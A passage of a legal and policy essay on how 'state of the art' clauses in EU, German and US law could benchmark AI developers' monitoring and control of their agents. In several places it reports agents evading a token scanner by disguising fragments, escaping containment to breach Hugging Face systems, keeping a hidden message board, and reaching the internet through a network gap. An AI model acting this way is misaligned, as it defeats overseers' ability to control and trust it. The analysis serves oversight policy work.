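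The Court did not define "accessible" and left its interpretation to national courts. Its Advocate General, Giuseppe Tesauro, had given the example of a study published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to find. Researchers post most work on AI oversight free online, usually in English, so a published method would nearly always be accessible, though one that exists only in a competitor's internal documents presumably would not be.

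The case is of limited use as a model because it concerns a defense against liability. The more knowledge the law attributes to manufacturers, the harder it is for them to avoid paying for harm, but the rule doesn't require them to adopt any particular precaution.

A new directive replaces the old one for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. It keeps the defense and the Court's objective test, although member states may withdraw the defense under certain conditions. Under the new directive, knowledge gained after the product was first sold also counts if the manufacturer still controlled the product at that time, for example through updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers controls it for as long as anyone uses it. If researchers published a way of detecting a dangerous defect a year after release,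 that developer could have trouble arguing that the defect was undiscoverable.

### Two versions of the phrase in the AI Act

The AI Act refers to the state of the art both for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The two references are worded differently and probably set different levels of obligation.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from very advanced capabilities and could affect the whole European market. Developers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The requirement to use standardized protocols conflicts somewhat with the requirement to reflect the state of the art. If an international standard takes about three years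 to write, as Pistillo noted, a standardized protocol will often describe what was advanced three years ago.

Article 55 applies the phrase "state of the art" only to testing. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, lists the article's other duties: to assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Read literally, the article requires a developer to use advanced methods to find out whether a model is dangerous, but does not require equally advanced methods to control it.

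For high-risk systems, Article 8 of the EU AI Act requires developers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In German terms, "generally acknowledged" lowers the standard toward the generally accepted rules. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which examines how to assess the robustness of high-risk systems, treats state-of-the-art practice as widely accepted good practice. It proposes that European standards bodies keep a repository of such practices and their limitations, from which developers could choose what suits their system. A method pioneered by one laboratory would not belong in that repository until others had adopted it.

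How much a company must do also depends on the wording around "state of the art". A company that must "take into account" the state of the art has to consider it, but may do less if it has good reasons. European data protection law uses this wording and also lists cost as a factor. A company that must use "at least" the state of the art may not do less.

### How the Code of Practice uses the phrase

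The stronger formula, "at least", appears in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all of it, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded, only these four are on the Commission's list of signatories. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign. The other four graded companies still have to comply with the Act, but they have not accepted the Code's definitions.

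The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code, including its glossary. The glossary defines a best practice as whatever the providers of these advanced models accept at a given time as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". An "appropriate" measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and may be a best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative.

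The chapter's lead drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, so a best practice is one that a very small group accepts. They also warned that the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10²⁵ training operations, could soon cover hundreds of models. If many weaker companies joined the group whose acceptance counts, the standard for "best practice" could fall, just as adding weak firms to a pool lowers the median.

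The Code uses its terms for different tasks:

| What the developer must do | Level required |
|---|---|
| Write a safety framework and keep it current (Measures 1.1 and 1.3) | State of the art |
| Evaluate the model (Measure 3.2) and bring out its full abilities in tests (Appendix 3.2) | At least state of the art |
| Model and estimate the risks (Measures 3.3 and 3.4) | At least state of the art |
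| Test whether safety measures work (Appendix 3.3) | At least state of the art |
| Monitor the model after release (Measure 3.5) | Appropriate |
| Put safety and security measures in place (Measures 5.1 and 6.2) | Appropriate |

No measure explicitly requires best practice. The term matters mainly because a best practice can be "appropriate", and because Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep a record of why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer method.

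Like the Act, the Code sets a higher standard for testing than for control, and oversight involves both. Monitoring a model's outputs is one of the examples in Measure 5.1, so a developer's monitoring only has to be appropriate, but its tests of whether the monitoring works have to be at least state of the art. A developer could therefore use a weaker monitor than its competitors, as long as it tested the monitor with the most advanced methods and could show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

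Under this arrangement, companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as CSET points out, so a developer with a mediocre monitor and a lenient criterion could pass. The arrangement leaves companies free to choose their methods and is strict about evidence, which would be sensible if someone independent decided what risk was acceptable.

One recital in the Code, however, recognizes that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method is enough for the risk to be "conclusively ruled out". Hardly any developer could conclusively rule out that a capable agent will sabotage its work. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could therefore rely on the recital to treat state-of-the-art oversight as the normal requirement and make developers justify anything less. But the recital only guides interpretation,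 and a company could reply that the drafters would have written "state of the art" into Measure 5.1 if they had meant to require it.

The Code also gives the AI Office a good view of leading developers' practices. Signatories must give the office their full safety frameworks within five business days of approving them. They must also submit a report describing each model's safety measures and their limitations, normally by the time of release. The public gets much less, because companies must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticizes this condition because it limits outside scrutiny. The AI Office could therefore use these documents to compare developers' oversight methods, but most researchers able to judge the comparison could not see them.

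### Who decides what is at the forefront

To fill the gap they found in the Act and the Code, Eder and colleagues argue in their 2026 memo that a wider community of experts, including academics and civil society, should decide what is state of the art, rather than developers' practice alone. They reason from the Code's wording that if a best practice is what providers accept, and the state of the art goes beyond best practice, then something other than providers' acceptance has to establish the state of the art. They suggest peer review, independent reproduction of results, or structured consultation of experts. Under this approach, anyone can advance the state of the art, including a university group that has never trained a large model.

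A method would then have to be available, proportionate and verifiable. It is available if developers can actually adopt it. Eder and colleagues do not insist on full publication, and would accept partial disclosure where revealing how a monitor works might help people evade it. A method is proportionate if it offers a good balance of effectiveness and burden, with more burden justified where the risk is high or uncertain. It is verifiable if developers document it openly enough for independent people to check it, and make any test results reproducible.

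The verifiability test requires more than the older European rules do. An engineer in the Kalkar case could have argued from theory, and the emissions directive requires only that a technique be effective and usable. Requiring verifiability makes sense for AI oversight because a reviewer who approves code with a hidden defect may never find out about it.

Eder and colleagues also propose a procedure for updating the state of the art. Experts and officials would first monitor for gaps, such as a new kind of risk that no current method addresses. Developers, academics or anyone else could then do research to fill a gap and share the evidence with the AI Office, through secure channels where necessary. The AI Office would assess the method, with help from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts if the claim was contested, and announce that the state of the art had changed. A register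 would list the methods that currently qualify, with restricted access to sensitive details.

The register has a precedent in IT security. TeleTrusT's *State of the art* rates individual security measures with a standardized method, publishes the completed assessments and updates them after public discussion. But many companies can buy and try out the measures TeleTrusT rates, which makes them much easier to judge than an internal monitor for one company's unreleased model.

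The plan also depends on the regulator having enough skilled staff. When the safety chapter's drafters published it in July 2025, they wrote that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier developments. They recommended a foresight unit to do that, and a safety unit of 100 staff. Without units like these, developers would probably have to do the monitoring step themselves.

A simpler approach would be to infer the state of the art from what companies already do. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, comes close to this in *Implementing the "state of the art"*, which says that operators of critical infrastructure can identify the state of the art from national and international standards or from models proven in practice. Operators and their associations may also write a security standard for their sector and ask the BSI to confirm that it is suitable.

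Basing the standard on what operators already do has advantages. A method in daily use is clearly feasible and has worked under conditions that no published experiment reproduces. Operators also know their systems better than the agency does. But Schmitz worries that industry associations have an interest in getting their current best practice approved, and that outsiders may not learn which criteria they used. With five or ten AI developers, an association would be little more than the regulated companies themselves.

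Eder and colleagues interpret the Code more convincingly, since a definition that goes beyond accepted practice cannot just mean accepted practice. But developers' practice can still matter. If one developer oversees its models much better than the rest and the others have not accepted its method, its practice also goes beyond best practice in the Code's sense. A best-available benchmark would start from that developer. Under the memo's approach, its method could also qualify once outsiders had checked it.

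### Does an undefined clause guide anyone?

Engineers who have to comply with these clauses complain that they cannot tell what to do. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) argues that nobody can verify the Act's technical obligations for generative AI without first turning its open standards into explicit numbers. The paper offers 43 criteria that a computer can check and states every threshold it uses. On the two systems tested, these checks reproduced the findings of a manual expert audit with about a quarter of the labor. But the thresholds are the paper's own reading of the Act, and the paper acknowledges that people can reasonably disagree about them until enforcement and official standards settle the matter.

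Official standards may not settle what the law requires either. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) examines the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The legislators left the details to European standards bodies, as they usually do in product safety law. Those bodies typically avoid hard questions of value, such as how many errors are too many, and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates. Each institution can therefore leave the question to another, and the developer ends up deciding alone what error rate is acceptable.

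*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) wrongly advises industry readers that "state-of-the-art" in the Code represents current best practices. The glossary puts the state of the art beyond best practice, so a company that followed this guidance in good faith could aim one level too low.

The objection is weaker against a state-of-the-art clause than against a word like "appropriate". A regulator applying "appropriate" has to decide how much oversight is enough, while one applying "state of the art" has to decide whether one method is better than another, which it can sometimes find out by testing both on the same planted faults. The clause also gives some guidance before anyone has fully defined it. A developer that uses no automated monitoring, when several competitors have published results from theirs, can see that it has a problem. But the clause helps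 much less with choosing between two good monitors, which is the choice the leading companies face.

Enforcement could add the missing detail about what "state of the art" requires. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including by fines, since 2 August 2026, but in the first four months it seems to have published no enforcement decision on this question. The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the companies that signed the Code set up to help them apply it consistently. For now, each signatory decides which methods qualify and keeps its reasons on file in case the AI Office asks for them.

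### American references to industry practice

American legislators mostly refer to practices that the industry already accepts. California's SB 53 requires large developers to address "industry-consensus best practices". A developer must then follow its own published framework, but the statute sets no minimum standard for the practices in it. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, required developers to review their safety protocols every year in light of changes in industry best practices. Amendments that the governor negotiated when she signed it brought the law much closer to California's.

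The bills before Congress in December 2026 differ more. The FRONTIER Act, which refers to "widely-accepted" approaches, is stricter than SB 53 about what a framework must contain, but it does not require more advanced methods. Under the SAFE AI Act, the federal body that would set levels of human oversight could consider or ignore the best developer's practice when choosing a level.

In German terms, "industry-consensus" and "widely-accepted" both describe the generally accepted rules of technology, the level that the constitutional court criticized for lagging. The lag could be worse in AI than in German engineering. When most of an industry consists of a few companies, two or three of them can keep an expensive oversight method out of the consensus just by not adopting it. (American courts do not have to accept an industry's custom as sufficient care in a negligence case, so a company that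 followed the consensus could still be liable.)

### Three hard cases

In three hypothetical cases, whether a method counts as state of the art depends on the definition. In the first, university researchers publish a technique for catching sabotage by coding agents, and two other groups confirm that it works, but no developer uses it. In the second, one developer has a monitor that catches far more planted faults than its competitors' monitors do, but it has never described the monitor to anyone. In the third, every developer has employees skim a sample of its agents' work, but nobody has ever tested whether the skimming catches anything.

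| Standard | Published but unused | Secret, used by one developer | Used by all, never validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules (Germany) | No | No | Probably |
| State of the art (Germany) | If it is ready for practical use | Doubtful | Not just because it is common |
| Best available techniques (EU) | If it is affordable and works at scale | Not unless others can get it | Only if it is the most effective |
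| "Best practice" in the Code | No | No | Yes, if developers think it is best |
| "State of the art" in the Code, as Eder and colleagues read it | Yes, if feasible and proportionate | Only after independent checks | No |
| "Industry-consensus" or "widely-accepted" practice (US) | No | No | Yes |
| Clean Air Act floor | No | Its results count | Its results count |

A purely practice-based benchmark, such as a floor like the Clean Air Act's, would miss the published technique because no developer uses it. On the memo's reading, the Code could require the technique as soon as the AI Office was satisfied that developers could adopt it. That is an advantage when academics do much of the research. But a method that worked on the researchers' small model might fail on a much more capable one, so it would be reasonable to ask for some evidence from practice, such as a trial by one large developer,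 before requiring it of everyone.

References to consensus do the most harm when everyone uses a method that nobody has tested. All the developers skim samples, so skimming is widely accepted, but the whole industry could be as wrongly confident as the supervisors in *Looks Fine to Me*. The German rules offer a little more protection because a generally accepted method must also have proven itself in practice. But if nobody ever finds out which faults the reviewers missed, the method will seem to have done so. Of the standards that refer to methods, the memo's version addresses this problem most directly, because it requires methods to be verifiable and an untested method would fail. Even then, the Code might let a developer keep skimming samples as an "appropriate" safety measure if the developer tested it properly and the results were good enough.

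The secret monitor is the hardest case. On the plain words of the Code, it seems to be at the forefront of technology. Yet competitors cannot copy a monitor they have never heard of, and a rule that penalized them for this would be hard to defend. The European tests of availability and accessibility would mostly protect them, so the best oversight in the industry might have no effect on what the law requires of anyone but its owner. The owner could hardly claim that knowledge in its own laboratory was inaccessible to it. Eder and colleagues offer a partial solution that works only if the owner comes forward. The owner could let the AI Office and a few outside experts check the monitor without publishing all of it.

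Under the Clean Air Act's approach, a regulator would need only the developer's score on planted faults, not an account of how its monitor works. In the earlier example, five developers averaged 77.2 percent and the best scored 92. If a secret monitor had raised the best developer's score from 82 to 92, it would have raised the average from 75.2 to 77.2. The other developers would have to find their own ways to reach the higher average, and some might fail.

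## Ranking AI developers' oversight practices

A legal minimum based on developers' scores is useful only if the scores rank the developers correctly. Nobody seems to have tested the leading developers' oversight on the same planted errors. The comparisons that researchers and advocacy groups published in 2025 and 2026 are mostly of documents. They can distinguish a company with no safety policy from one with a detailed policy, but they help much less in deciding whether Anthropic, Google or OpenAI oversees its models best.

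### Results, effort and procedure

A regulator could measure what oversight achieves, how much of it a developer does, or whether the developer followed a particular procedure.

The most direct measure of results is the share of planted errors that an overseer catches, weighed against its false alarms. An automated monitor can score each action for suspicion, and someone then chooses the score that triggers an alarm. Suppose one developer's monitor catches 75 percent of planted errors when it flags 1 percent of sound actions, and 80 percent when it flags 10 percent. At the same two false-alarm rates, a rival's monitor catches 60 percent and 90 percent. The first monitor ranks higher at the 1 percent rate and the rival's at the 10 percent rate, so the regulator has to fix the false-alarm rate before comparing them.

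The choice of false-alarm rate determines how much human review is needed. If agents take a million actions a day, a 1 percent rate produces about 10,000 false alarms. Checking them at two minutes each is full-time work for more than 40 people. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real, and reviewers may stop looking closely.

Planted errors can also be too simple. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods. When a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, the model split the token into two disguised fragments and rebuilt it while its program was running. Each step could look acceptable by itself. A regulator that planted only single bad actions would not find out whether a developer could catch this kind of sequence, so some planted errors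 would have to span several steps.

OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the entire sequence. To test it, the company replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. That may have been enough to decide whether to let employees use the model again. But OpenAI gave neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate, so nobody can compare the monitor with a competitor's. The model also did not always misbehave in the same way on replay.

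Counting real incidents would be a poor substitute, because developers can report only the incidents they notice. The count would also reflect both the model's behavior and the quality of its oversight. A well-behaved model under a careless monitor could produce as few incidents as a badly behaved model under a good one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each has shortcomings. Much of this concerns how the model behaves.

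The share of AI activity that a developer reports reviewing depends on which activity it counts. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around their containment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said afterwards that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads", as Fortune (2026) reported in August. If those workloads made up a tenth of the agents' activity, OpenAI could truthfully have reported reviewing 100 percent of high-risk workloads or 10 percent of all activity. Its agents had also spent months leaving each other notes on a message board that employees did not know about.

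日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal work in which its frontier models used tools, and nearly all other use of those models. This is a real improvement, but once several developers monitor everything, a regulator can't rank them by the share of activity reviewed. Unless the regulator counts human and automated review separately, a transcript that a person reads for an hour also counts the same as one that a cheap model scans in a second.

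Procedure is the easiest to check, since an outside review either took place or did not. It is also the easiest to satisfy superficially. A developer that gave its reviewers a week with a finished model could get the same "yes" as one that gave them three months with its internal records. A critical review, such as METR's of Anthropic's risk report, would also count the same as a favorable one.

Safety cases are similarly hard to rank. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a developer has written such a document, but experts could take weeks to decide whether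 its argument is better than a competitor's, and they might disagree.

Much oversight of AI agents would not qualify for a work-practice standard, because a regulator could practicably measure the results. Sabotage may be very rare in practice, but testers can stage it. If an overseer catches all of 300 independent staged attempts, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the overseer misses fewer than about 1 percent of attempts of that kind.

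Prescribed procedures are better suited to slow or hidden events that no short test reproduces well, such as agents building a secret message board over several months. The regulator might require developers to keep agents' storage separate and to inspect any files the agents share. Incident disclosure also suits a prescribed procedure. At OpenAI, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements, 日本時事新聞 reports. Outsiders can check that this procedure exists, but they can't count the incidents that nobody proposed.

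### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

Some oversight practices do have published figures. OpenAI reported in its November 2026 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does this, also called Control Room. The system connects every research job that runs a model, including jobs that train and evaluate agents, and stops their output if it goes down itself.

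The order takes effect on the servers that run the model, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job did not include a way to stop it. The 35-second delay occurs because those servers check for permission to keep running and briefly store the last answer. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero, according to 日本時事新聞.

This would make a good benchmark measure because it has a clear start and end, shorter is better, and an inspector could test it by ordering halts without warning. Other developers could run the same drill with any software, so they would not have to copy Control Room to match its speed.

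But the time is measured only from when somebody decides to intervene, and much can happen before a job stops. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

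In total, the run continued for roughly 162 minutes after the first query. If the employee had ordered a halt when acknowledging the alert, and the system had stopped the run 35 seconds later, it would have ended about 16 minutes after the first query. Detection and acknowledgement would have taken nearly all of that time, and the 35-second figure doesn't include them. A regulator should therefore time the whole interval from the first forbidden action to the last.

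Even the whole interval is only a rough guide to the harm an agent could do. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematics problem. If each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions in the 35 seconds before they stopped. At the same pace, 50 agents at a smaller developer would take 6,000 actions in ten minutes. The smaller developer would therefore have fewer actions to undo, despite its longer interval.

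The figure also applies to research jobs, so it is not evidence that OpenAI could stop a model that customers are using just as quickly. Stopping a model's output might not stop a program that the model had already started on another machine, so a drill would have to check for that separately.

### What the published comparisons found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It checked each policy for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection against model theft, and conditions for halting development. All 12 policies include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a plan for updates. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

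METR does not rank the companies, and a ranking based on its entries would not help a regulator find the best practice. Six of the twelve companies would tie for first place because they have all nine elements: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four. These totals show which policies contain all the usual elements, but not which of those policies is best.

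The Future of Life Institute made finer distinctions in the July 2026 edition of its index. It collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The experts applied absolute standards instead of grading the companies against each other, and each could choose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each of six domains, then averaged the domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

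Five companies appear in both comparisons:

| Company | Elements in METR's comparison, of nine | Future of Life Institute grade for safety framework | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 9 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | C | D |
| Meta | 9 | C- | F |
| xAI | 6 | D | F |

The experts saw large differences between frameworks that contain the same elements. The right-hand column is more relevant to oversight because the existential safety domain includes an indicator on how companies monitor and control their models during internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same letter grade in that column, and six of the nine companies have an F.

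But internal monitoring is only one of four indicators in that domain, and there are six domains. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, it would make up about 4 percent of the overall grade. Other indicators include watermarks, whistleblower protection and military contracts. These may be good reasons to admire or criticize a company, but a benchmark for oversight should not use the overall grade.

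The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies publish, can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. xAI, which had answered before, did not and fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall may reflect worse disclosure rather than worse practice. The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI's grade doesn't account for the breach or the controls that followed.

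Comparisons of policies can go out of date. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* has since listed versions 3.0 to 3.4. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic retreated from earlier commitments to pause development in version 3.0, and Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have weakened theirs too. METR's count could still include a policy that mentions halting, even if the commitment had become much weaker.

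Readers also can't easily tell from a policy when a company will act on it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, outside experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed its own limits. In August, the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. People who know the policy and these events could still disagree about whether OpenAI should have stopped sooner.

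Pistillo found this looseness throughout the first generation of policies. One of OpenAI's early thresholds depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone making a weapon. He also warned that the policies differed too much for anyone to check one against another. He quotes a British government department's suggestion that thresholds should be specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree". A ranking of oversight should meet that standard too, but one built on current frameworks probably would not.

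Developers' oversight practices are hard to rank because their policies cover different risks. A company could appear to manage its risks better because it had chosen easier ones. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's policy covers models that manipulate people or resist control, while Cohere's covers malware and discriminatory output. There are smaller differences even within one company. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with legal requirements such as the EU AI Act in mind. It overlaps with the company's Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

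### An invented example with five developers

Suppose a regulator avoids these problems by testing oversight directly. It plants errors in the work of five developers' agents and fixes the false-alarm rate at 1 percent. Suppose also that Developer A catches 90 percent of the errors, B 80, C 70, D 50 and E 40.

The best score is 90 and the median is 70. Twelve percent of five firms is 0.6 of a firm, so the Clean Air Act's rule for large industries would not identify a single top performer. The best-five rule again includes all five firms, so the floor is the industry average of 66. A, B and C already pass. D has to improve by 16 points and E by 26, while A could weaken its oversight by 24 points and still comply.

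If the regulator rounded 0.6 up to one firm, the legal minimum would be 90 and four of the five developers would fail. Averaging the top two scores would set it at 85. The same test results can produce legal minimums that differ by 24 points, depending on the method. Legislators who wanted a demanding benchmark would have to write one into the formula, because "the best performers" is largely undefined with so few developers.

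Chance also affects the scores. A developer that catches 80 percent of errors in the long run will usually score between 72 and 88 percent on a test with 100 planted errors, so B could easily tie with A or C. With 1,000 planted errors, the range shrinks to about 77.5 to 82.5 percent, which is narrow enough to separate the five developers. Testing on that scale seems feasible for short coding tasks, but it would be much harder for errors that unfold over several days of an agent's work.

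### How a model's ability affects the ranking

The scores in the example may also reflect how hard each model's errors are to catch. Suppose the test uses errors that the models made and experts later identified. A weak model might call a function that does not exist or forget to close a file, while a stronger model might write code that runs without crashing but does the wrong thing in rare cases.

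Developer A could therefore rank first because its model is weaker. Suppose A's errors are mostly obvious and C's are mostly subtle:

| Invented figures, in percent | A, weaker model | C, stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that are obvious | 90 | 40 |
| Obvious errors caught | 95 | 100 |
| Subtle errors caught | 45 | 50 |
| All errors caught | 90 | 70 |

C is better than A at catching both obvious and subtle errors, yet its overall score is 20 points lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A benchmark based on the bottom row would make A's oversight the industry model, and a developer that copied A's method instead of C's would get worse results.

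OpenAI's experience suggests that the effect is real, although the company did not publish catch rates that would show its size. OpenAI reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment in which they work. The long-running model often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness and then posted its work on a public website, despite instructions to post only on the company's internal Slack. Controls that had looked adequate with earlier models looked much worse with this more persistent one.

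More capable models can also improve oversight, because developers often use their own models as monitors. A company with a stronger model may face subtler errors but have a better monitor to find them. How well oversight works then depends on the gap in ability between the monitor and the model it checks, and it's not obvious whether that gap widens or narrows as both improve.

Some of the difference between models comes from developers' choices that a regulator might want to reward. OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor, and a model that writes out an intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Training a model to reason openly may therefore raise a developer's catch rate without any change to the monitor. A regulator should probably give credit for this, because developers can influence how openly their models reason, unlike brick kilns, which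 can't control how clean their clay is.

That would not justify giving the same credit for a weak model. Whether to correct the results for model ability depends on what the ranking is for. If the regulator wants to know how many errors get through, it should use the uncorrected results, along with the number and seriousness of each model's errors. If it wants to find the oversight method that others should match, it has to compare methods on errors of similar difficulty.

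### Subcategories or a shared test

The regulator could correct the ranking by dividing developers into subcategories by the ability of their models, much as EPA does with types of plant. It would need a measure of ability that applies to every developer. An AI-assisted summary of OpenAI's proposal, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a possible common measure to be used alongside other tests. Perplexity may track general ability quite well, but two models with the same perplexity could differ in how long they can work alone or how well they hide a mistake.

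There are also too few developers to divide into subcategories. If C and D have the strongest models in the example, their subcategory has a floor of 60, the average of their scores of 70 and 50. A, B and E form the other subcategory, with a floor of 70. The developers with the strongest models, whose errors might do the most damage, then have the more lenient standard. C passes easily, and D needs to improve by only 10 points instead of 16.

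Different numbers could produce a stricter floor for the stronger models. But if strong models make errors that are harder to catch, subcategories will tend to lower the standard for them, which might be fair to their developers but would make little sense as a way to protect the public.

A shared test set deals with the problem more directly. The regulator would give every developer's overseers the same transcripts of agents' work, some sound and some with known errors, and hold them all to the same false-alarm rate. On a set with equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors, A would catch 70 percent and C would catch 75 percent. Because C is five points better on both kinds of error, it would lead by five points whatever the mixture.

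The test would have to change often, because developers could train their monitors on any transcripts they had seen. A set of transcripts that separated good monitors from bad ones in January might also be too easy by June, as models improved. The regulator would keep needing new, difficult errors from the strongest models, and only the companies that own those models could provide them before the models were released.

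Some monitors would also do badly on another company's transcripts for reasons largely unrelated to their quality. A monitor might rely on its own model's private reasoning or on signals from inside the model, and ordinary transcripts include neither. Excluding such monitors would be a serious mistake if they turned out to be the best available, but testing them only on their own models would bring back the original problem.

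A regulator could run both tests by having each developer's overseers check a shared set of transcripts and a set from their own model, then publishing the two scores separately. If a developer did well on its own model and badly on the shared set, the regulator would have reason to ask whether the model was unusually easy to oversee or the monitor was specially adapted to it. Where companies agreed, each could also check the others' transcripts. With five developers, that makes 25 combinations of overseer and model, enough to see which overseers do well across all the models and which models' errors are hardest to catch. Sharing these transcripts would require the companies to hand over records they normally keep secret.

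Leading developers have at least endorsed the general idea of common standards. OpenAI has promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and preserving human control. Its proposal for shared safety checks would start with how well people can monitor a model, but it leaves open the threshold and how a developer would pass, both of which a benchmark would need to specify.

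### Developer, model or deployment

The published comparisons rank companies or their policies because companies publish information in that form. This is useful for a law because a company can be held responsible. But one developer may oversee its models very differently in different settings, and a company-wide average would hide those differences.

OpenAI divides its work into three stages. During research, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it does not yet trust training to make a model safe. When employees start using a model outside the sandbox, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behavior, automated filters and monitoring. After public release, it adds investigations of suspicious users. A developer's oversight could be the best in the industry after public release but mediocre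 during research.

Comparing models would not solve this, because the same model passes through all three stages. Comparing only released models would be worse, because it would exclude the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. In the index published that same month, the Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before, not after, making a model widely available to employees.

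Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that developers' frameworks rely on standards the developers chose themselves to judge safeguards, and that they focus on whether a model stays inside its limits. He sees safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who deploy and use the model, so a developer can follow its framework fully while the system remains unsafe. He accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can still reduce the risk.

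His argument supports comparing deployments, meaning a particular model with its tools, its monitor and the people who respond to alarms. In the September incident, a test of the monitor alone would have recorded a success because it raised the alarm within minutes, yet the job still ran for hours. His argument also extends to "society", which is further than a benchmark for oversight needs to go, since nobody can plant errors in society and count how many are caught.

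A regulator could group deployments by what the model can access, so that developers are compared on similar deployments. Coding agents with access to a company's own source code would form one group, and chatbots that can only answer questions would form another. Each developer would get a separate score in each group and would remain legally responsible for all its deployments. Five developers with three kinds of deployment each would produce 15 scores instead of five, but the scores would not be independent of one another, because a company with careless staff would probably do badly in more than one group.

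Deployments run by customers are harder to include. A bank that builds an agent on a developer's model may have its own reviewers, and the developer may not know how carefully they work. The regulator could base the developer's score only on tests of the monitoring that the developer runs itself. The bank's own oversight would then need a separate standard, calculated from a much larger pool of firms.

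## How the benchmark moves when practice improves or declines

The 66 percent floor in the five-developer example reflects how well those companies oversaw their models on the day of the test. Both their oversight and their models will change afterwards, so the law has to specify when and how the floor changes.

Legislators can choose among three update rules. With automatic recomputation, the regulator reruns the formula on fixed dates and the result becomes the new floor, even if the regulator disagrees with it. With periodic review, the regulator must look at the evidence on fixed dates but decides for itself whether to change anything. With an open-ended clause such as "state of the art", the requirements change as soon as practice or knowledge changes, without any official act.

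An open-ended clause doesn't need updating, but nobody can say on which day the duty changed. A developer whose monitor qualified in March might learn from an inspector in September that it stopped qualifying in June. Automatic recomputation gives everyone a number and the date it takes effect, but it repeats any mistake in the formula. Periodic review lets the regulator correct such mistakes, but it also allows the regulator to leave the benchmark unchanged when practice shifts.

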